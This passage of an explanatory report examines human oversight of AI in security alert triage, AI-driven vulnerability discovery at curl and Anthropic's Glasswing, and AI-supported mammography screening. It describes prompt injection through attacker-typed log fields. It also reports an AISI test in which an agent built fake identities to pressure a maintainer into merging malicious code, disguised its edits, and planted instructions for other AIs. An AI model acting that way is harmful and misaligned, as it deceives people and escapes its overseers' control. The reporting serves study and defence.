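| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 54% | 83% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of those working without AI. Its verdicts made little difference when it wrongly flagged a harmless email. Each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email, and it always came after the emails the agent had flagged, so analysts may have expected it to be harmless. Bono's comparison leaves out the analysts who got the agent's order without its verdicts. Including them could have separated the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts.

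Bono concludes that analysts add little by checking emails the agent has cleared, so the agent should close them. Whether that is right depends on how much more harm a missed malicious email does than a false alarm. At the 95% accuracy Bono's participants were told to expect, 50 of every 1,000 emails the agent clears would be malicious. At the rates in the table, analysts who see the agent's verdicts would catch 27 of those 50 and wrongly flag about 133 harmless emails. Their review is worthwhile if a missed malicious email does more than about five times the harm of a false alarm. Bono's scoring gave four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one, which narrowly supports automatic closure. A company that fears ransomware might well choose a ratio of a hundred to one. It could also have analysts examine a sample of cleared emails without seeing the verdicts.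 If they examined all 1,000 this way, they would catch about 41 of the 50 malicious emails but wrongly flag about 330 harmless ones.

Banstola and colleagues observed six experienced analysts at the university's centre using an agent in their daily work between late April and the end of July 2026. The analysts used it on 108 alerts of their choosing. The agent could search and read but could not lock an account or close a case. The analysts used all or part of its text in 98 closing reports but kept its verdict in 72. In 34 cases they deleted the action it recommended and filed a report recommending none. They never added an action that the agent had not proposed.

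Much of the disagreement arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the agent lacked. The agent classified 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Students on that campus often set up this service for their own projects, but the agent had no information about how common this was. However, nobody independently checked the analysts' decisions, and an intruder using the same service might have looked much like a student.

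Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time. They compared logged times with the agent to the analysts' own estimates of their times without it. One analyst closed cases in a median of 20.6 minutes with the agent, but had estimated that a routine case took 8 minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30. Another said towards the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion". Such reliance could begin the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

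Analysts seem aware of the danger. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 practitioners said their worries had shifted from frequent false alarms to the attacks they might miss by relying too heavily on language models. Bono's results suggest that this concern is justified.

### Why the analyst needs the raw evidence

At first the university's analysts used the agent for only three cases in more than four weeks, although its text was correct. They wanted to see the results for themselves, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. Banstola and colleagues then made the agent's tools attach screenshots of the pages they had consulted. Use rose, and after further changes the analysts used the agent in nearly half of the centre's cases during the last four weeks of the deployment.

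The screenshots helped because a separate browser takes them, whereas the language model that writes the report can invent a search result. In one case, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The address looked like the other evidence in the draft, and the analyst discovered it was invented only by asking where it had come from.

A genuine screenshot can mislead too. One alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background. The agent looked up the malware and reported it as though it were on the computer being investigated, but nothing connected the two. A screenshot of the malware's page would have shown that the malware exists, but not that it was on that computer. An analyst had to check the alert and the computer's own records to find the mistake.

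Attackers can also write some of the evidence, because logs record whatever a visitor types into a username field or puts in a web request. An intruder can use this for prompt injection, for instance by typing a sentence that looks like a note from the security team declaring the event harmless. In the experiments in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), planted text distorted a model's summaries much more easily than its classifications of events. This is a problem because a busy analyst reads the summary first. In the raw log, the analyst would see the sentence in a username field, where no honest user would put it, and recognise it as a sign of an attack.

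Nearly half of Bono's analysts accepted the false all-clear even though they could open the original email, its list of links and pictures of where the links led. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The relevant log line should therefore appear next to each claim in the summary, so that analysts can check the claim without searching for the evidence.

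### Containment without approval

The argument for letting software contain an attack by itself is that people often respond too late. In Prophet's survey, alerts waited an average of 55 minutes for an analyst (median 23), and a thorough investigation then took about 75 minutes (median about 45). An intruder who needs half an hour to reach other machines will usually have done so before the analyst finishes. Sivesind (2026) goes further in *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, writing that the first minutes now determine whether an intrusion stays local or becomes a catastrophe. This claim is based on Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), a vendor's analysis of more than 750 major incidents.

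Much of that delay, though, is time alerts spend in a queue, not time analysts spend judging them. Prophet's figures cover alerts in general, and analysts presumably reach the most alarming ones sooner. If software put the accountant's stolen account at the top of the list and woke an analyst who could decide within five minutes, she would comfortably beat the average intruder. She would still be too late for the one who needed 4 minutes, and nobody could approve a response in time to stop the one who needed 27 seconds. Speed is therefore a strong argument for automating the response to the fastest attacks, but for ordinary ones it is partly an argument for better ranking and more staff at night.

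The case against automated response is that a wrong block does immediate damage, often to people unconnected to the attack. Locking the account that runs payroll on the last working day of the month could leave everyone unpaid. Disconnecting a hospital server could make patients' drug charts unavailable during treatment. An attacker who understands the rules could also trigger them deliberately, by making an important account look compromised so that the defenders shut it down.

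Singh, Bono and Banstola and their colleagues did not test how often automatic containment hits the wrong target, but two of their studies give some indication. In Microsoft's internal measurements, about 80% of the phishing agent's malicious verdicts were correct, so roughly one in five flagged a harmless email. Quarantining a harmless newsletter does almost no damage, but locking out one innocent employee for every four intruders would be a serious burden. Of the 30 cases that the agent at the university drafted as malicious, analysts closed 7 as harmless. Banstola and colleagues regard only one of the seven as a clear error and the others as judgement calls. In four of them the firewall had already stopped the traffic, so further containment would have achieved little.

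The usual compromise is to let software take narrow, reversible steps at once, have an analyst review them afterwards, and require approval for everything else. In the accountant's case, the software could end the session and demand a new sign-in with a code from her phone. That stops a thief who has only her password and delays a travelling accountant by about a minute. Locking her account for half an hour is a bigger step but still affects only one person. Wiping her laptop, disabling a whole department's accounts or disconnecting the payroll server would need a person's approval. Which steps to automate depends on whether waiting for approval or wrongly blocking someone is likely to do more harm.

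Even a reversible action can cause harm. An analyst can reconnect a hospital computer after ten minutes, but a nurse may have needed a patient's chart during that time. Centres therefore need a list of accounts and machines that the software must never touch by itself, drawn up with people who know what those machines do. A limit on automatic locks per hour is also useful. It would have stopped the software after it locked out the first few of the forty employees on the new mobile network.

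Review afterwards also has to be quick. If automatic locks joined the ordinary queue, a wrongly locked-out employee might spend 23 minutes without access before anyone looked at the case, judging by the median wait in Prophet's survey. These locks should go to the front of the queue or expire automatically unless an analyst confirms them.

Automatic closure deserves at least as much scrutiny as automatic containment, because its errors go unreported. An employee whose account is wrongly locked will phone the help desk, but nobody phones about an alert that the software wrongly closed. According to Crowley, centres most often report the number of incidents handled. That number doesn't reveal missed attacks either.

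Checking a random sample of closed alerts helps find those the software closed wrongly, but slowly. Suppose the software closes 2,500 alerts a day and is wrong about one in a thousand. An analyst who re-examined 50 closed alerts a day would find a wrong one about every 20 days, and by then the software would have wrongly closed about 50. Planting simulated attacks among the alerts, as in X-ray screening, would show sooner whether attacks were being missed, and whether the software or the analyst had missed them.

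## Checking software flaws found by AI

Analysts in a security operations centre look for intruders who have already got in. Software maintainers, who look after a program's code and decide which changes go into it, try to find and fix vulnerabilities before intruders can use them. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let an attacker steal data or take over a computer. AI models now find vulnerabilities much faster than maintainers can check and repair them.

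Many maintainers work on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to, and many are volunteers. A well-documented example is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. In *The pressure*, its founder, Stenberg (2026), says it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else.

### From discovery to repair

Suppose a model reads curl's code and concludes that a malicious server could make the program overwrite part of its own memory. That is only a hypothesis until somebody runs the affected version and reproduces the fault. Reproducing a flaw used to be a hard part of a reporter's work, but Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that AI tools now often produce a good demonstration after a prompt or two.

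Someone then has to judge how serious the flaw is. A crash under a combination of settings that nobody uses is a minor bug, while a flaw that lets a stranger run code on millions of phones is an emergency. The curl project's published policy has four severity levels, based on factors such as how difficult the attack is and what the attacker would gain.

The reporter sends a serious flaw to the project privately, so that attackers don't learn of it before a fix exists. Under curl's policy, a member of the security team replies to confirm that a person has seen the report. If the team accepts the report, they write a fix in a private copy of the code, draft an advisory that tells users which versions have the flaw, and give the flaw a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue. The fix becomes public at most 48 hours before the release that contains it, which leaves time for final tests.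 Users are safe only once they install that release.

AI has made it faster to find and demonstrate flaws, but people still do most of the remaining work. In May 2026 Stenberg was spending nearly all his days verifying claims, assessing their importance, writing patches and advisories, and tracing when each flaw had entered the code. AI tools also propose patches. In a batch of reports that curl received in November, some patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix.

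A false report takes as long to check as a real one but doesn't lead to a repair. In a 2025 post listed with *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of them might have only three hours a week for curl. The team can dismiss crude reports in minutes, but false reports that are long and well written take more time.

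### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own software. It had withheld the model from the public for fear of misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update on the programme, reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its figures for these scans show at what stage findings are held up.

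The scans had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. The other 493 real flaws, more than a quarter of those assessed, were less serious than the model had estimated.

These percentages describe the model's output, not the quality of the review. Anthropic doesn't report how often the firms accepted a false finding or rejected a real one, though it concedes that they can make both kinds of mistake.

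Maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: most reports were still within the 90 days that finders customarily wait before publishing details, it had probably missed patches that maintainers released without an advisory, and maintainers were already overloaded.

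Anthropic's public dashboard tracks flaws of every severity. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the May counts of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November counts.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, the models added about 91 candidates a day and maintainers patched about 3. The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic removed duplicates from its totals before the November update (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

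The 90-day explanation no longer holds for the early reports, because every flaw that maintainers had received by 22 May was past that limit by late August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, which is very unlikely, about 60% of them would still have lacked a known patch in November. Duplicates and unannounced patches could lower that share, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

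Flaws also wait before they reach a maintainer. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%), but maintainers had received only 1,862 by this route. Some of the others are duplicates or flaws a maintainer is unlikely to fix, which Anthropic still counts as valid. The company also says limited capacity is holding back many confirmed flaws. Roughly 28,000 candidates were still waiting to be reviewed or reported. The firms start with the findings that look most serious, so the confirmation rate may not be the same for the rest.

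Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. If those findings are as reliable as the ones the firms reviewed, the check would have removed only about six false reports per hundred. The check also corrects severity ratings and gives the maintainer a report from a security specialist, which may save more time than the filtering does.

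Organisations that can assign staff to the work have repaired flaws much faster. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says its customers were fast largely because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. This suggests that repairs are held up mainly by a shortage of people who know the code and have time to change it.

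### Doubts about the figures

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the May update. He found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking to be trusted. Overloaded maintainers could plausibly explain the missing patches. His second objection was fair at the time, because withholding details protects users who haven't updated but also prevented outsiders from checking most of the early claims.

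On the day of the update, Anthropic had published a ledger of flaws that it had reported or planned to report, but an entry contains little information about a flaw until the period for private repair ends. The company first added findings to the ledger about three months later. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, compared the ledger with the dashboard in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421. He also counted 245 withdrawn findings and questioned Anthropic's rate of valid findings, partly because withdrawals and duplicates outnumbered fixes. The mismatch between the totals is a better criticism than that inference, which is weak because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details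 and creates a new one, and a real flaw can go unfixed because nobody has time to fix it.

Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more useful. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude placed 91.5% in the top two levels and maintainers placed 51.3% there. Maintainers may be inclined to play down flaws in their own programs, but the outside firms also lowered many of the ratings. Inflated ratings make it harder to decide what to fix first. If half the flaws rated urgent can wait, a maintainer still has to examine all of them to find out which ones.

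An AI scanner can find a real bug but wrongly report it as a vulnerability. In November 2026, OSS Scanner, a new Anthropic service that scans open-source projects that sign up, sent the curl project 45 reports of vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The last report was completely wrong, and its proposed patch would have created the weakness it described. Overall, 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Other projects would probably confirm a larger share, because curl's code is unusually well tested and its maintainers had recently raised their threshold for a vulnerability.

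An earlier scan of curl with Mythos, in May, had reported five vulnerabilities, of which only one was real. Stenberg concluded that the hype about the model was "primarily marketing", according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*. That judgement now looks too harsh for Anthropic's tools in general. A researcher at the company used OSS Scanner to find a flaw that Stenberg ranks among curl's worst in a long time. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. A maintainer who had stopped reading after the minor findings would have missed this flaw. The fix came out in an October release, which the project brought forward by a few weeks because of one significant report, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

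### False reports and true ones

Curl had earlier struggled with incorrect reports. From April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which pays people for finding vulnerabilities. The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards. In most years over 15% of reports proved to be vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Even at 1.5 hours a report, the low end of Stenberg's estimate, the time spent on reports per confirmed vulnerability rose from about 10 hours to about 30.

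Stenberg tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Those he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

AI was only part of the problem. In July 2025 Stenberg classified about 20% of that year's submissions as "AI slop", or careless machine-written reports, and about 5% as genuine vulnerabilities. He suspected that some of the other bad reports also came from AI, but often couldn't tell. He also thought that curl's bounty had attracted bad reports. But other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as Ruby's and Node's, saw no comparable rise, so money alone doesn't explain why curl fared so badly.

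A few months later, the false reports had almost disappeared. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to about 15% or 16%, although almost every report now involved AI. Ending the bounty may have helped, but maintainers from more than two dozen other projects described the same change when Stenberg informally asked them, which suggests that better AI tools were the main cause.

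The number of reports also rose, and by May curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025. Halfway through that release cycle, the team had already confirmed 12 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Stenberg's wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time, and he was worried about his colleagues.

Stenberg considers the accurate reports a much harder problem than the false ones. A project can discourage false reports by removing the reward, and it loses nothing by rejecting them. A true report requires a patch, an advisory and a release, and ignoring it leaves users exposed. A more accurate AI leaves less to correct for a reviewer who only approves or rejects its output, but it creates more work for a maintainer, who has to act on each correct finding.

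The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, writes that the maintainers were greatly relieved, returned to neglected parts of the code and took holidays. One report reached his private email, and he ignored it. No emergency arose, and paying customers kept their support. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. A quiet month is weak evidence that they hadn't, since attackers who found a flaw would have had good reason to keep it secret.

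### A maintainer who refused malicious code

Maintainers also review code that strangers offer to their projects. In July 2026, one maintainer refused a contribution from an AI agent that had invented people to support it.

The agent was taking part in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 2, in a single run.

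In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the contribution in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI has found no evidence that this caused harm.

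The maintainer had several advantages over a developer who approves a coding agent's commands. The code came from a stranger, which is a reason for suspicion, and the maintainer could read it instead of relying on what its supposed supporters claimed. Nothing would change until the maintainer approved the code, so it stayed out if the maintainer hesitated. Other people could also see the proposal and question it.

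The maintainer's refusal of one contribution prevented one kind of damage but did not stop the agent. The agent also sent messages and files directly to people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems. A maintainer could not block these actions by refusing a contribution. The activity began on 25 July and ended on the 28th, when AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems and shut down the runs within about an hour.

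One refusal is also weak evidence of how often maintainers catch malicious code. A maintainer who catches nearly every attempt would probably have refused this one, but a maintainer who catches only half would have refused it half the time. Successful attempts are less likely to come to light. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A maintainer with a report to check every day and a queue of unfinished patches has less attention for a plausible contribution.

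The agents' behaviour is just as hard to generalise from. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told them to avoid manipulating people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and AISI could not establish when that agent understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI plans to restrict internet access and monitor tests as they run, so that it relies less on a stranger noticing a problem.

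### What waiting costs

A long queue is dangerous mainly because attackers may find the same flaws first, and they don't announce what they find. Stenberg warned in April that attackers could use the same tools to find vulnerabilities before projects had the time and people to fix them. That was a judgement rather than a measurement, but Garrity offers some evidence that different people find the same flaws. In Anthropic's ledger, he found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

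Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send its backlog to maintainers at its early pace. The backlog has since grown, and Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day between the May and November counts. At that rate, reporting all the candidates that remained in November would take more than four years, although many will not need a report because they will turn out to be duplicates or false.

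Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 serious flaws are waiting in a queue and attackers have a 1% chance each month of finding each one. They would have found about 10 after one month and about 59 after six. An extra day spent checking a single fix adds very little risk compared with six months in the queue. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks, so for many flaws the queue is probably the longer delay.

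Rushing a fix is a poor way to save time, because when curl announces a vulnerability, researchers immediately use AI to search the fix for omissions and the surrounding code for similar mistakes, and attackers can do the same. More maintainers would shorten the queue without that risk. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to pay for them, though he doesn't expect much to change.

Curl has instead reduced how much work it does in private. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws against curl's users. High and critical flaws, which make up less than a tenth of reports in recent years, stay private until a fix is ready. This depends on the reporter's first guess at severity, because a serious flaw posted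 publicly by mistake would be visible to attackers at once. Stenberg thinks the risk is low because reporters almost never understate a flaw's severity.

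## Reading mammograms with AI

In breast screening, a missed cancer usually shows up later and a cancer registry records it, so researchers can count what reviewers missed as well as what they caught. Researchers have counted both in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, which is much stronger evidence than anyone has for coding agents or security alerts. An analyst who misses an attack, or a maintainer who misses malicious code, may never find out.

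### Two readers for every mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts. Screening programmes regularly offer mammograms to women, most of whom feel well. A radiologist decides whether the images look normal or the woman should be recalled for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a study of the German programme, reports that radiologists in screening programmes look at hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Bainbridge's doubts about how well people can watch for rare events therefore apply here too.

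European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany they work independently. In Skåne, the Swedish region where Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) ran their trial of AI-supported reading, the second radiologist can see what the first concluded. Two radiologists discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the paper on the trial, cites a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about 2,300 second readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

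Even with two readers, screening misses some cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Researchers who reviewed the earlier mammograms found that about 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, so their rate is an important measure of how well a programme works.

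### How the Swedish trial allocated readers

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial ran at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. A cancer charity and Swedish public bodies paid for the trial, whereas much of the evidence on coding agents and security alerts comes from companies that sell the tools.

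The AI system, Transpara 1.7 from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists decided whether to recall each woman. Lång and colleagues give the results by score for about the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
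|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The system failed to score another 306 examinations, which went to standard double reading.

A radiologist read the images with the score visible from the start. If the score was 8 to 10, she then looked at the images again with the AI's marks on suspicious spots. The researchers told radiologists to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so radiologists still read without AI in about half of their sessions.

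### Cancers found and cancers missed

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on interval cancers. The detection rates come from a 2025 analysis of all the women, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning. The false positives and the number of readings come from Lång and colleagues' interim analysis of the first 80,000 women. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

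| | With AI | Standard double reading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | Ratio 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | Ratio 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | p = 0.88 |
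| False positives (interim) | 1.5% (1.4–1.7) | 1.5% (1.4–1.7) | No difference |
| Readings (interim) | 46,345 | 83,231 | 44.3% fewer |

Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that radiologists found at screening. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they did not recall. Across all the women in the trial, readings fell by 44.2%. Nobody measured the hours saved, but Lång and colleagues estimate that one radiologist reading 50 examinations an hour would need 4.6 months to do the readings saved by the time of the interim analysis.

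The researchers set out to show that reading with AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The confidence interval allows for an increase of up to 18%, so the result narrowly met that standard. The rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* (2026) announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count but overstates the evidence.

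It is also unclear how much the additional detections helped patients. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the rate of interval cancers was only about 0.2 per 1,000 lower, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. That screening would have caught some of them, and finding those earlier may help. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case she was treated unnecessarily, a problem known as overdiagnosis.

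In the interim analysis, 22 of the 41 additional cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some such cancers never do. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), by an expert panel, views the full results more favourably because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

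### Why the arrangement worked

The radiologist had the narrow task of deciding whether to recall a woman, and she could check a mark on the image by looking at that spot. Sánchez contrasts this with a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complicated written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model scored 92% by itself. Sánchez's hypothesis, which the trial did not test, is that doctors may not have been able to tell when the model was right, because checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

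MASAI's radiologists also had independent information, because they saw the images and knew about symptoms that women had reported. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, symptoms such as a lump accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls. The radiologists also used their own judgment when the score was high. They recalled 189 of the 490 women in the highest-risk category, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have increased the AI group's recalls by about a third. A few of the other 301 women may have had cancers that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, but the interim analysis was too early to show this.

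The trial was safer to run because doctors could check outcomes later. Tissue samples confirmed the cancers in women whom radiologists had recalled, and two years of follow-up revealed interval cancers. The researchers had planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000. Security operations centres have no equivalent of the cancer registry for checking outcomes.

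The risk score focused human effort on the examinations most likely to show cancer. The 7% of examinations in the AI group that scored 10 contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. If second readers find extra cancers in proportion to how many are present, a second reading of just that 7% would keep about 85% of the benefit of double reading. The true figure may be lower, because a second reader is most useful for subtle cancers, and the AI may give some of those a low score.

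Lång and colleagues also intended the score to influence how radiologists read. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. A good risk score eases the trade-off between catching errors and making wrong overrides, because the reviewer can be more suspicious where suspicion is most likely to be justified. The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from this effect, from the marks or from the allocation of second readers, since the AI group had all three.

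Allocating human review by risk score could work in other fields, but only where the score ranks cases well and nobody can manipulate it. An intruder, unlike a tumour, can learn which behaviour gets a low score and imitate it, so a security centre would still need to check low-scoring alerts at random.

### When the AI is wrong

Radiologists are susceptible to automation bias. In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy among radiologists at every level of experience.

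| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows that the bias exists, but it doesn't measure how large the bias is in a real clinic. The experiment didn't use a real AI system, the readings had no consequences for patients, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use.

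Experience gave better protection than in the study by Dratsch and colleagues in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers examined brain scans for bulging arteries. When the AI marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without the AI. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so the difference between the two studies may be partly chance.

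A cancer that the AI fails to mark is more dangerous than a wrong mark, which at least gives the radiologist something to inspect. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study that tested the effect of such misses. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But the result resembles Bono's finding that security analysts missed more malicious emails when the agent had cleared them.

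These experiments can be reconciled with MASAI if the AI's errors are rare enough. Suppose the AI misses 15 of every 100 cancers, which is also the share of MASAI's screen-detected cancers that scored below 10. If radiologists' sensitivity for those 15 fell from 71% to 39%, they would miss about five more cancers. They would still find more cancers overall if the AI helped them find more than five extra cancers among the other 85. If the AI missed 40 of every 100, radiologists would miss about 13 more, and the AI would have to help them find more than 13 extra cancers among the other 60.

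Lång and colleagues argued that automation bias had done no apparent harm in MASAI, because false positives had not increased. This is weak evidence, since a radiologist who trusts a low score too much will miss cancers without raising false alarms. The final results on interval cancers are more reassuring, but they show only that women were about as well off or better on balance. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers that they would have noticed had the score been higher.

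Ordinary double reading has a similar weakness. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. A second radiologist in Skåne who sees the first one's conclusion may defer to it too. MASAI therefore compared two imperfect forms of review, and AI may have done relatively well partly because the second reading in ordinary double reading was not independent.

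Warning doctors about the bias may not be enough. In another 2026 trial in Sánchez's review, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained planted errors. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents (doctors training as specialists) sometimes changed their confidence in a rating but not the rating itself after seeing the AI's output. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

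### Whether doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination, and in one randomised trial this raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

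A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI for some examinations. In these colonoscopies, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) in the three months before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

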